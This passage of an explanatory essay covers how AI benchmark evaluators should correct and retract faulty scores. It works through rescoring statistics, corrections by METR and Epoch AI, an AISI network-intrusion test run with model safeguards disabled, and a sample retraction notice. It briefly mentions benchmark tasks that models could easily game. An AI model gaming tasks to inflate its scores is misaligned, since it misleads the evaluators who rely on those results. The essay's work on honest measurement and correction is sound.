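| B | 74.0% | 73.2–85.2% | 83.2% | 83.2% | +9.2 points |
| C | 73.0% | 68.0–80.0% | 77.3% | 77.6% | +4.6 points |

Fixing the bug raised the average score by 6.3 points, but it raised model B's score by 4.2 points more than model A's, turning A's 2.0-point lead into a 2.2-point lead for B. The average change doesn't show this reversal, so the evaluator should list the change for each model.

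It should also split each change into gains and losses. A's net gain of 25 tasks might come from 30 correct answers that the old tests had rejected, minus 5 wrong answers that they had accepted. Someone who saw only the net figure would think the tests had only been too strict. Scores for a single category can also change much more than the total score. If all 60 faulty tasks belonged to a group of 100 database tasks, A's score on that group rose by 25 points and B's by 46.

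Kendall's τ is a common summary of a change in ranking. If R of P pairs of models changed order, τ = 1 − 2R/P. It is 1 if the ranking stays the same and −1 if it reverses completely. One of the three pairs here changed order, so τ is 1/3. A leaderboard of 30 models has 435 pairs, so if only the top two models changed places, τ would be 0.995. An evaluator that had named the wrong winner could then truthfully report almost perfect agreement between its old and new rankings. Naming the pairs that changed order, at least near the top, is more useful.

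### Is B better than A?

B now leads by 11 tasks out of 500. To judge whether that could be luck, the evaluator should count the tasks that only one of the two models passed. Say B alone passed b = 40 and A alone passed a = 29. The models had the same result on the other 431 tasks. The standard error of B's lead is then

√{[(a + b)/n − ((b − a)/n)²]/n}

which comes to about 1.7 points. A 95% interval for the lead runs from roughly −1 to 5.5 points. The order has reversed, but the test doesn't show that either model is better.

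Combining the two models' separate standard errors would give 2.4 points, which is too large because both models tend to pass the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones. METR notes the same effect in its time horizons, where error bars for comparisons between models are somewhat smaller than those for single models.

The formula treats the 500 tasks as independent. If many are variations on a few problems, the true uncertainty is larger. METR has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. To calculate its intervals, it repeatedly draws random samples of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task.

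A's original lead was no more secure. If A alone had passed 44 tasks under the old tests and B alone had passed 34, A's 2.0-point lead had a standard error of 1.8 points. The evaluator should say that its first announcement was wrong and that the two models are too close to rank, rather than replace "A is the best model" with "B is the best model".

### Noise from rerunning

Regrading saved outputs adds no chance variation, because the models aren't run again. A's gain of 25 tasks on those outputs therefore has no margin of error. The repaired score still has a margin of error as a measure of A's ability, because another 500 tasks, or another attempt at these, would give a different result.

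Rerunning a model on the repaired tasks adds random noise to the measured change in its score. If the model passes repaired task i with probability pᵢ, the number it passes varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For a model with a 75% chance on each of 60 tasks, the standard deviation is 3.4 tasks, or 0.7 points on the whole benchmark. If the model always passes the same 45 tasks and always fails the other 15, a rerun adds no noise.

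Real models fall somewhere in between. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model had an even chance of passing each of 20 of the 60 repaired tasks, and always passed or always failed each of the other 40, the noise would be about 0.45 points. Running each task six times, as METR does, and averaging the results would reduce the noise to about 0.2 points.

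Rerunning some unaffected tasks can reveal that a model has changed, and it also measures this noise. If scores on those tasks move by a point, a one-point change on the repaired tasks is not evidence of an effect.

### Changes in a trend

Suppose C came out in January, A in July and B the following January. A straight line fitted to the published scores rises by 1.0 point a year, from C's 73.0% to B's 74.0%. A line fitted to the corrected scores rises by 5.6 points a year. The bug lowered the newest model's score the most, so the published scores missed most of the year's progress.

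To check for this, an evaluator should plot its corrections against the models' release dates. Adding a correction to each score changes the slope of the fitted line by the slope of a line fitted to the corrections. Here the corrections are 4.6, 5.0 and 9.2 points, which rise by 4.6 points a year, so the slope increases from 1.0 to 5.6 points a year. If the bug had lowered all three scores by nine points, the trend would have stayed the same, which is why small errors that grow over time distort a forecast more than large errors that are equal for every model.

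For quantities that grow exponentially, the same calculation can be done on logarithms. If a quantity doubles every D days and an error multiplies the latest model's value by k, that model appears D × log₂k days ahead of where it should be.

### Which published claims still hold

Most readers remember a sentence from the announcement rather than the table. The evaluator should collect every claim it made in words, write each as a condition on the scores, and check whether the corrected scores still meet it.

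| Claim in the announcement | Condition | After repair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the best model tested | A's score is above B's | A trails by 2.2 points | Fails, with no clear leader |
| No model has reached 80% | The highest score is below 80% | The highest score is 83.2% | Fails |
| Models have barely improved in a year | The slope is close to zero | 5.6 points a year | Fails |
| Every model passes two-thirds of the tasks | The lowest score is at least 66.7% | The lowest score is 77.6% | Holds |

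The limits had already shown that the last claim held, because even C could not fall below 68.0%. The evaluator could have reassured readers about it on the first day. The first claim's failure is the serious one because that claim was the main conclusion. Under the procedure proposed earlier, the evaluator would retract the result and publish the repaired one in its place.

### METR's correction of March 2026

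METR's correction is a good real case because it changed nothing except the analysis. In its model, as before, an agent's chance of success is σ(β(log h − log t)), with t for the task's length, h for the 50% time horizon and β for the steepness of the curve. For each agent, the fitting code should look for the h and β that make the observed results most likely. METR does this by maximising

L = Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

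over all tasks. Here p is the predicted chance of success, S is the share of attempts that succeeded, and w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family, which keeps a large family from dominating the result.

Until 3 March 2026, the code instead maximised C × L − β², with C set to 10. Analysts often add a penalty like the β² term to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its data, a technique called regularization. This term penalised steeper curves, so the fitted curve was slightly flatter than the data supported. METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

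Flattening the curve moves the 50% point in opposite directions for strong and weak models. Suppose a strong model passes 70% of two-hour tasks, and the curve pivots around that point as it flattens. With natural logarithms, the curve crosses 50% at 6.7 hours when β is 0.7 and at 8.2 hours when β is 0.6. If a weak model passes only 30% of tasks at its pivot, its 50% point is at a shorter task length than the pivot, and flattening shortens it further.

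The 80% horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%, equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). In the same invented example, it falls from 56 minutes to 49 because a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks. METR found in its real results that the penalty had generally lowered 80% horizons for strong and weak models alike, while it had raised strong models' 50% horizons and tended to lower those of weak models.

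When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. A 20% fall means the original figure was 25% too high, or about 0.32 doublings (log₂1.25). METR estimated at the time that horizons had doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, so the error made the worst-affected models look about six weeks more advanced than they were. It also made progress look faster than it was, because it raised the estimates for the newest models and lowered those for some of the oldest. METR did not include the doubling time before and after the fix in its explanation, though for many readers that would have been the most useful number.

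A penalty that pulled each model's β, the steepness of its curve, towards the average would have had some justification. METR compared ways of fitting the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and checking how well each method predicted the results on it. The best method gave every model the same steepness. That result gave no justification for pulling β towards zero, where task length would make no difference to success.

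#### The change of task suite five weeks earlier

METR (2026) had also changed its published horizons in January 2026, when it released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. That was a much bigger change than the March correction made to any recent model, but the 138 minutes was an estimate from a different set of tasks, not a miscalculation.

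The two changes are easy to confuse, because a reader who looked up one model in December, February and April could have found three different numbers. The last two would have had the same version label, since METR kept the name Time Horizon 1.1 after the March fix. The January release also included some repairs. METR says it generally removed or modified tasks because their descriptions were confusing, a model could easily game them, or the scoring had errors. It did not report how much of GPT-5's 55% came from these repairs and how much from new tasks.

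METR measured the effect of the new software separately by running three models on the new tasks in both the old system, Vivaria, and the new one, Inspect. The time horizons were almost the same. For OpenAI's o3, for example, they were 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. An evaluator can measure the effect of a bug in the same way, by changing one thing at a time and rescoring the same models at each step. Epoch AI's announcement of the repaired FrontierMath did not include such a comparison.

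The effect on the trend depended on the period. For the trend since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days with either set of tasks, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131. That is about a 20% shorter doubling time and 26% more doublings per year, but METR described it as progress being 20% more rapid. An evaluator that reports a changed trend should say whether its percentage refers to the doubling time or to the number of doublings per year.

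### Does "within the error bars" excuse a systematic error?

A 20% error is well within METR's 95% confidence intervals, which usually extend a factor of two each way and are even wider for the newest models. One could argue that such an error hardly matters, because a careful reader would never have relied on that much precision. A note by a METR researcher on the limits of time horizons gives this view some support. He had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. He thought METR's most important results were the long-run trend and a forecast based on it.

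For a reader interested in one model, the argument is mostly right. If a 95% interval extends a factor of two each way on a logarithmic scale and the estimate is 25% too high, the interval will contain the true value about 90% of the time instead of 95%, which is a real but modest loss.

The loss grows as the benchmark improves, because adding tasks narrows the interval without reducing the bias. If METR had enough tasks to halve the interval's width on that scale, the interval would contain the true value only about 76% of the time with the same mistake. Such a narrowing is plausible, since the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate before the January release and 2.3 times afterwards.

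METR's intervals are less useful for comparing models because they show how much a horizon might change with a completely new set of tasks, and most of that uncertainty cancels out when two results come from the same tasks. In METR's software comparison on the old suite, all five models' new horizons fell inside the old intervals. But a task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better in Vivaria. Anyone who checked only the intervals would have missed this difference. METR warned that the intervals overstate the variation between runs.

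Several errors can also shift a result in the same direction. After finding the faulty penalty, METR tested how much other choices would have changed its results.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty (the correction) | Up to 20% lower | Generally higher |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
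| Use only private tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower | Smaller effect |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0–60% possible | Perhaps 20% higher, with 0–50% possible |

Nearly all of these alternatives lower the 50% horizon of the strongest models. METR found that reasonable choices generally give estimates inside the confidence intervals, but a reader who sees an interval around 12 hours for Opus 4.6 would not guess that most of those estimates fall below 12 hours.

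One of METR's tests shows that the corrected statistical model can still give misleading estimates. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there had flattened it, much as the penalty did, and raised the original estimate. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve, and since May 2026 its results page has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

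The task lengths are another source of error. METR measures them by timing skilled people, or has a researcher estimate them when nobody has completed the task while being timed. In January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured time. By METR's analysis, 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models that complete them. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what the horizons would be without noise. For Opus 4.6 this gave 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours, though METR warned against relying heavily on the figure.

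The reductions in the table overlap, so they can't be added together. When METR gave every AI model the same steepness, adjusting for noisy lengths lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by only 6%, compared with 36% under the usual statistical model. To get a combined figure, an evaluator has to make all the changes at once and recalculate the result.

Confidence intervals are a fair guide to how prominently to announce an error, but not to whether to correct it. An evaluator that finds a 20% error and knows its direction can remove it, whereas it can reduce sampling noise only by adding tasks. METR corrected every affected time horizon, even though the changes were well inside its confidence intervals. It said less about the size of the changes at first. Its update log entry read "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covered the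 correction in half a line. The figure of up to 20% appears in the longer analysis.

### Effects that cannot be measured

Some results cannot be rescored. When METR changed its task suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. If only a few tasks were faulty, an evaluator can still give limits for such models' corrected scores. This is harder when the fault affects every run, as a recent disclosure from the UK AI Security Institute shows.

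In December 2026, AISI, a government institute that tests advanced AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI disclosed with these results that a misconfiguration had given the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI said they effectively started as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network.

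If the error affected all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, no sound runs are left, so s is 0 and m equals n. The limits on its success rate with the intended access are 0% and 100%. The ordinary statistical uncertainty is small by comparison, since a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. That calculation applies only to the network as AISI set it up, and more runs with the same misconfiguration would not show what the models could do without the extra access.

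An evaluator in this position can still give the likely direction of the error. Extra access probably helped the models or made no difference, so their success rate from the intended starting point is probably the same or lower. The evaluator can also sort its claims by whether they depend on the fault. The runs are good evidence that the models can work through this network once they have some access to it, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that failed every attempt, should still hold if that model had the same extra access.

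According to Thesis9, the next version of the test will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. Comparing the results from each will show how much a foothold helps the models tested in that version. The comparison won't give the exact effect of the December error unless AISI also reruns the same models on the old network with the access it had intended.

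AISI disclosed the error when it published the results, so it had no earlier, unqualified score to correct. Readers could still miss the error, because the abstract of the full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), mentions that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards but doesn't mention the extra access.

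## What the notice should contain

An evaluator can base much of its notice on the rules for journals. Under COPE's 2019 guidelines, a retraction notice should identify the article, be labelled as a retraction to distinguish it from other kinds of notice, and state who is retracting the article and why. It should also be prompt, factual, free to read and linked to the article.

The 2025 version adds rules about disclosing who raised the concerns. The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), an interview with COPE's executive officer, quotes them. If an institution's investigation raised the concerns, the notice should mention the investigation. If an outsider raised them, the editor can name that person where relevant and with permission. According to Retraction Watch, COPE now also wants notices to follow NISO's recommendations.

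These rules are for articles, so an evaluator has to add its own fields for scores and rescoring. Of the 13 fields proposed below, ten are required because readers need them to decide whether to keep using a score and how far to trust the correction. The other three are desirable, and an evaluator can publish without them and add them later. It helps to say which fields are required. COPE brought back a mandatory Code of Conduct in 2026 after members told it that the looser Core Practices were not clear or specific enough.

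| Field | Status | Basis | Harm if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and type of notice | Required | COPE; unlabeled journal notices | Readers mistake a retraction for a routine update |
| What was wrong | Required | COPE; journal notices with useless reasons | Users can't tell whether the fault matters to them |
| Affected versions and models | Required | COPE's rule on identifying the article, extended to AI tests | People keep quoting wrong scores or stop using sound ones |
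| Old and new scores, with uncertainty | Required | Special to AI tests | Nobody can match the correction to a number they copied |
| Conclusions that change and that stand | Required | Journal notices that don't explain how far an error reaches | Readers go on believing a false claim |
| How the evaluator rescored | Required | Special to AI tests | Readers can't separate the repair from chance |
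| What remains unchecked | Required | Special to AI tests | Readers assume that everything else is sound |
| Dates | Required | Journals rarely disclose when they learned of a problem | Nobody can judge the delay or find decisions made during it |
| Conflicts of interest | Required | COPE's rule on conflicted editors; evaluators' overlapping roles | Readers don't know who gains from the correction |
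| Who is responsible | Required | COPE; journal notices that name no editor | Readers have nobody to question |
| Cause | Desirable | Special to AI tests, which often share tools and contractors | Other evaluators overlook the same fault |
| Who found the fault, and how | Desirable | COPE's 2025 rules | The finder gets no credit, and readers don't know where anyone looked |
| Steps to prevent a repeat | Desirable | Few journal notices describe what happens next | Readers can't judge the next version |

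### Naming the result and describing the fault

The title should include the benchmark, its version and the kind of notice. Scholastica, which makes publishing software for journals, lists twelve kinds of update that a journal can register with Crossref, a service that issues identifiers for articles. The list has separate labels for an author's mistake (corrigendum) and a publisher's mistake (erratum). An evaluator that runs its own tests and publishes the results is both author and publisher, so it can use "correction" for both.

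COPE generally discourages partial retractions because they make an article's status unclear. Benchmarks are easier to divide, since each category can have its own score. But an evaluator that retracts only one category's score, such as virology, should say in the same sentence whether the overall score is still valid.

One faulty grader can affect hundreds of results. Under COPE's 2025 rules for batch retractions, as Retraction Watch describes them, when a journal retracts many papers because of the same organized manipulation, each notice should state that the article is one of a group. A notice attached to a single model's score should likewise state that the same fault affected other models and where to find the full list.

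COPE also recommends offering a new review to authors whose papers may have been unfairly included in a batch. An evaluator could give each developer a few days to check the regrading of its own model's outputs, provided the public warning is already out and no developer can veto a new score.

Writing a notice mostly means describing the fault. COPE's chair complained to Retraction Watch that a notice will sometimes "just say this paper has been retracted". COPE council members advising a journal on one case called "internal policy reasons" too vague to be a good reason for retraction. A benchmark notice is reasonably clear if someone who has never seen the code can tell which results were wrong and in which direction.

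METR's log entry, "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", fails this test. Most readers don't know what regularization is, and those who do can't tell which models the mistake helped. METR could have written, "A penalty in our curve-fitting code made recent models' 50% time horizons up to 25% too long." This is also one line, and it would have given readers most of what they needed.

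The notice should give the cause of the fault as well as the fault itself. The fault might be that a test requires a function name missing from the instructions, and the cause is whatever let that test into the benchmark. OpenAI's post on SWE-Bench Pro explains the cause well. The tasks come from open-source projects, where programmers often settle the details in long discussions and then write tests for one specific change, so the description and the tests don't always fit together when someone turns them into a task for a model. Anyone who builds a benchmark from similar material can use that explanation to look for the same fault. Finding the cause can take much longer than finding the fault, however, so publication shouldn't wait for it.

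### Reporting the scores

The notice has to show each old score beside the new one, because someone who copied "76.0%" into a report six months ago will search for that number. It should include the uncertainty of the new scores and of any lead it reports between models. It should also specify whether the evaluator dropped the faulty tasks, regraded saved outputs or reran the models. For the field on conclusions, the evaluator can use its list of claims from the original announcement, with each marked as holding or failing.

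The notice can be short. Epoch AI's January 2026 changelog entry on two faulty FrontierMath problems was about 150 words long.

Evaluators are most likely to leave out what they have not checked, because including it makes the correction look weaker. A note by Epoch AI on Grok 4, a model from xAI, shows why readers need this information. In July 2025, connection errors interrupted 8 of the 48 problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Epoch AI sent these straight to grading, which usually means they count as wrong. It reported a score of 2%, or one problem out of 48, along with the number of interrupted problems. Readers can therefore work out that Grok 4 might have passed as many as nine problems, or 19%. The published standard error of two percentage points does not cover this possibility.

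The notice should include the dates when the fault entered the benchmark or its software and when it was repaired, so that readers know which scores to distrust. It should also include the dates when the fault was first reported and when it was confirmed, which show how long the evaluator took to investigate. An evaluator that doesn't know when the fault began should say so and treat every score from before the repair as suspect.

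### Who found the fault, who gains and who signs

People who report errors often like to be credited. Retraction Watch found that many of the sleuths who hunt for bad papers favored COPE's rule on naming sleuths, though several cared more about getting unreliable papers out of the literature. Naming the person who reported the error is therefore desirable but not essential, and some people will have good reasons to stay anonymous.

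If the person who found the error works for a developer whose own model gains from the correction, the notice should disclose that connection under conflicts of interest, even if the person remains anonymous.

FrontierMath shows the harm of disclosing a conflict of interest late. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had needed OpenAI's permission to make this public. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many problem contributors had not known the details, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more systematic and open with them.

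Epoch AI's later disclosures are much more exact. In its post on GPT-5.4, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, plus 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions. An evaluator can use these figures to check whether access affected the scores, which a bare statement that OpenAI "supports" the project would not allow. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the shared set and 42% of the held-out set. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the shared set and 55% of the held-out set. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 20 held-out problems in Tier 4, the comparison could easily miss a real effect.

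A developer that had the old answers to an evaluation may also receive the corrected ones. That would give its next model an advantage over rivals, so the notice should include the date the developer received them.

Journals don't agree on who should sign the notice. COPE concluded in a discussion that the journal can be the author of record, since a retraction is an editorial decision, and that the text can then say whether the paper's authors agreed. *The need to define the names of editors in retraction notices* argues for naming the editor as well, because editors supposedly approve the wording. It examined 18 notices from COPE's member journals, found through one website, which are too few to give reliable rates. All the notices from the publisher Wiley named an editor, and most of the others did not. A third of the 18 did not mention whether the authors agreed.

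Ideally, the evaluation organization signs the notice and names one person to answer questions. If that person also wrote the faulty grader, someone else should approve the notice. Developers don't need to agree to a correction of their scores, but if one disputes the new figure, the evaluator can easily add a sentence noting the dispute.

### Flaw reports for AI systems

The nearest existing form in AI is for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems, such as racial bias in medical imaging, rather than errors in evaluations. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes this proposal by Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and colleagues. Longpre says that people who find a flaw now either email the developer privately, after which nobody may hear of it again, or shame the company on social media. Neither ensures that anyone fixes the problem.

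The researchers propose three remedies. The first is a standard flaw report, based on those used in software security, which would help developers reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. The second is legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, since many companies' terms discourage outside testing. The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public register of known flaws and what developers have done about them. In April 2025, the team was planning a prototype website for the reports and discussing a trial of the center with possible partners.

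Readers of an evaluator's correction notice mainly need to know which published numbers have changed, whereas a developer who receives a flaw report mainly needs to reproduce the problem. A good flaw report therefore can't replace a notice, but it can make one easier to write. An evaluator that accepted bug reports on a form like those used for flaw reports would already have a description of the fault, the finder's name and the date of the report.

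For evaluators, the register may be the most valuable part of the proposal. Appel points out that a flaw in one AI system often turns up in others with similar training data or a similar design. Evaluation bugs spread similarly when several evaluators use the same harness or buy tasks from the same contractor. An evaluator that fixed a shared grader could warn all the others with one entry in the register.

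San Joaquin and colleagues' deprecation reports are closer to a correction notice because they are for a benchmark's users, but they would not include guidance on what to do with an old score.

### A sample notice

The notice below is for the invented benchmark of 500 coding tasks, whose evaluator has to retract its main result and publish a new one.

> **Retraction and republication: "A is the best model", Coding Benchmark 1.0**
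>
> We retract our claim of 9 February 2026 that A is the best model we have tested. In 60 of our 500 tasks, the unit tests required function names that the instructions did not give, so they failed working programs. We have repaired the tests and regraded all three models' saved outputs.
>
> A's score rises from 76.0% to 81.0% (±3.4 points), B's from 74.0% to 83.2% (±3.3) and C's from 73.0% to 77.6% (±3.7). The 95% interval for B's lead over A runs from −1 to 5.5 points, so we cannot say which is better.
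>
> Two other claims were wrong. Models have passed 80%, and scores are rising by 5.6 points a year, not 1.0. Every model still passes two-thirds of the tasks.
>
> Version 1.0 had this fault from its release in January 2025. An engineer at B's developer reported it on 2 March 2026. We confirmed it on 5 March, posted a warning on 12 March and released version 1.1 on 17 April. We reviewed every task that any model had failed and 60 random passes, which were all correct. We have not checked the other passes.
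>
> We had copied the tests from existing projects, and our reviewers had seen the solutions. A programmer who has not seen the solution will now attempt each new task before release.
>
> A's developer pays for our computing. An outside statistician checked this notice.
>
> Lead maintainer: name and email address

The notice begins with the withdrawn claim because many people will read only the first paragraph. It does not announce B as the new winner. The sentence about reviewing every model's failures is important because B's developer reported the fault and B gained the most. Without that sentence, a reader could reasonably suspect that the evaluator had looked only at the tasks B's developer complained about.

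The ± figures are 95% margins for individual scores, so the notice gives a separate interval for B's lead. With 30 models instead of three, the notice would link to a table of scores and mention only the changes in rank.

### Three real notices

No evaluator wrote its notice with this list in mind, so the grades below measure how useful the notices are to readers rather than whether anyone broke a rule. "Yes" means the evaluator provided the information in its notice or an accompanying announcement. "No" means the documents graded here don't include it.

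For METR, the grades cover the log entry of 3 March 2026 and the longer note of 20 March. They do not cover a post on X about the correction, which METR's progress report appears to link to. For Epoch AI, they cover the changelog for version 2 of FrontierMath, the newsletter that announced that version, the warning of 11 May, and posts that appear in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. For OpenAI, they cover its post on SWE-Bench Pro.

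| Field | METR | Epoch AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and type | Partly: a correction, but with no list of results | Partly: a new version with the label "update" | Partly: the retraction is at the end, not in the title |
| What was wrong | Yes | Partly: "small but critical errors" | Yes |
| Affected versions and models | Yes | Yes | Partly: the public task set, but no affected scores |
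| Old and new scores | Partly: a chart, and "up to 20%" in words | Partly: on separate pages | No |
| Conclusions | Partly: nothing on the change in trend | Partly: similar rankings, higher scores | Partly: nothing on which old results stand |
| How it rescored | Yes | No | No: it rescored nothing |
| What remains unchecked | Yes | Partly: some models still without scores | Partly: signs that its count is low |
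| Dates | Partly: the repair only | Partly: the warning and the repair | No |
| Conflicts of interest | No | Yes | Partly: reports its own models' scores, but does not call this a conflict |
| Who is responsible | Partly: one researcher's note | Partly: the organization only | Partly: the organization only |
| Cause | No | No | Yes |
| Who found it, and how | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steps to prevent a repeat | No | No | Partly: advice for new benchmarks |

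METR fully meets four of the ten required fields, Epoch AI two and OpenAI one. These totals depend on one set of judgements, and another reader could easily change several grades to or from "partly". The gaps in each column are more informative than the totals.

METR's grades come almost entirely from the note it published 17 days after the log entry. The note was unusually frank, acknowledging that one clear mistake raises suspicion that there are more.

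Epoch AI's notice was better in January, when it corrected two problems, than in June, when it corrected or removed 147. In June it did not say whether it had regraded saved answers or rerun the models, or how many of the errors were in the questions and how many in the answer keys. It could have published a short table of four or five kinds of error, with a count for each, without revealing any of the private problems. Describing all 147 individually would have been impractical. Epoch AI did explain in its posts that it had first added version 2 scores for a selection of notable models and that others would follow, so readers had no reason to treat a missing score as a bad result.

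OpenAI described the faults and their causes best. It also reported that its human reviewers found more problems per task than its AI agents did, which suggests that the agents' count was conservative. But it published no corrected scores, partly because Scale AI maintains the benchmark and OpenAI could not correct other companies' results. OpenAI could still have rescored its own models on the tasks that passed both reviews. Instead, it told developers to "carefully examine results", advice that is hard to follow without a list of the broken tasks.

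None of the three notices gives the date when someone first reported or suspected the fault, so readers can't tell how long each evaluator knew of a problem while its old scores were still in use.

### Would a long form discourage disclosure?

The small academic groups that maintain many benchmarks may think thirteen fields are too much work. Journals have apparently made little use of the standard retraction form, which gives this worry some support. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE) now publishes a version of that form.

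That form suggests a partial answer, because after the tick boxes it has a final box where the editor condenses the details into the text for publication. An evaluator could likewise keep the full record internally and publish a page like the sample. Most of the record will already exist if the evaluator has traced and rescored the affected results properly. For a small correction, one line in a monthly list can include the version, the fault, the affected model, the old and new scores and the date.

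Evaluators should also be free to write "unknown" in any field, because a form is much more likely to delay disclosure if a missing answer prevents publication. "We don't know when this fault began" is useful to readers, and the evaluator can replace it later. Nobody has tested whether a shorter form leads to more disclosures, and it would not stop an evaluator from hiding an error.

### Blame and lawsuits

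Readers may take an explanation of a fault as an accusation against whoever caused it. The evaluator can avoid much of this by describing what was wrong with the work. For example, the notice could say "The tests required function names that the instructions did not give", which anyone with access to the tasks can check. Calling the contractor careless would judge a person or company without adding any information about the scores. COPE's 2019 rule that notices should be factual and avoid inflammatory language serves the same purpose.

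Journals face a harder version of this problem because many of their cases involve possible misconduct. COPE's executive officer told The Scholarly Kitchen that US law limits what a university can share about an investigation. Universities therefore give editors only what the law allows and tell them what the journal may publish. Editors can still correct the paper without the withheld details. An evaluator in a dispute with a contractor can likewise publish the fault and the new scores now and leave the field for the cause blank until the dispute ends.

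Even a carefully worded notice carries some legal risk, because a customer who chose a model based on a wrong score might use the notice as evidence against the evaluator. It is sensible to have a lawyer check statements about other people and companies. But if the lawyer also makes the description of the error vague, customers can't learn from the notice what went wrong, and those who keep relying on the wrong score may cause the evaluator a bigger problem later.

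There is some evidence that precise explanations protect people who make honest errors. Scholastica quotes Ivan Oransky, a founder of Retraction Watch, as saying that researchers who retract a paper for honest error don't lose citations when the notice explains exactly why the paper was retracted. That finding is about scientists' citations, and the consequences for an AI evaluator could be different.

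### Details that could reveal secret tasks

A notice can include every required field without revealing the text of a private task. For example, Epoch AI did not reveal the subject of either Tier 4 problem in its January 2026 entry. It also printed the 12-digit answer that several models had given to a misprinted problem, which was safe because that problem was already public.

If a benchmark has only one private task about a certain kind of software, a notice that names the software and describes the missing requirement may give away much of the answer. In that case, the evaluator can describe the fault more generally and say that it has done so. It should still be specific about the scores, because they reveal very little about the task.

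Secrecy also affects developers unequally when one of them already has access to some of the tasks. OpenAI can see most of FrontierMath's private problems, so it may have details that Epoch AI withholds from the public to protect those problems, even though it is one of the companies Epoch AI is testing. In the changelog and newsletter for version 2, Epoch AI did not mention whether OpenAI had received the corrected problems and solutions. It could have done so in one sentence without revealing anything about any problem.

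## Marking old results and telling the people who relied on them

A notice reaches people who look for it. Someone who copied a benchmark score into a paper six months ago has no reason to look, so the evaluator also has to mark the old score and contact the people most likely to be relying on it. Journals have the same problem with retracted papers, and researchers have found that a notice alone achieves little.

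### Citations after retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched more than two million open-access articles for passages citing 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They counted a citation as post-retraction only if it appeared after the calendar year of the retraction, which gave most citing authors time to learn of it. Of 13,252 post-retraction passages, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider found these by searching for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn" in or near the citing sentence, looking for articles that also cited the retraction notice, and reading every match. They may have missed some unusual wordings, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that few citations acknowledge the retraction.

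Retraction seems to reduce citations. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study in which citations fell after retraction for 240 of 250 papers, although papers also tend to lose citations as they age. The remaining citations appeared in much the same parts of articles as before, which suggests that authors were using the retracted papers for the same purposes.

Notorious papers are an exception. From 2011 to 2018, 72% of citations of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism acknowledged its retraction. Few benchmark scores will be that well known. Errors can also spread indirectly. In one case study, 23 articles relied on information from a retracted paper without citing it, because the information came from other articles.

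According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, Jodi Schneider has suggested that many authors cite retracted papers unknowingly, and that such citations may depend on how visible the retraction is. Publishers can mark their own copies well. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* reports that 93.5% of 108 retracted articles had a watermark. Databases are less reliable. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared four databases and found that 21% of the publications marked as retracted in at least one were unmarked in another. Scopus had not marked 32% of those it covered, and Web of Science had not marked 4%. Some of these gaps are harmless, because 29% of the 201 items the team checked by hand were retraction notices, not retracted papers. But existing marks can also be hard to find. In Retraction Watch's *‘A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing’* (2024), a researcher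 describes a single database that put the mark in the title of one paper, the abstract of another and a different field for a third.

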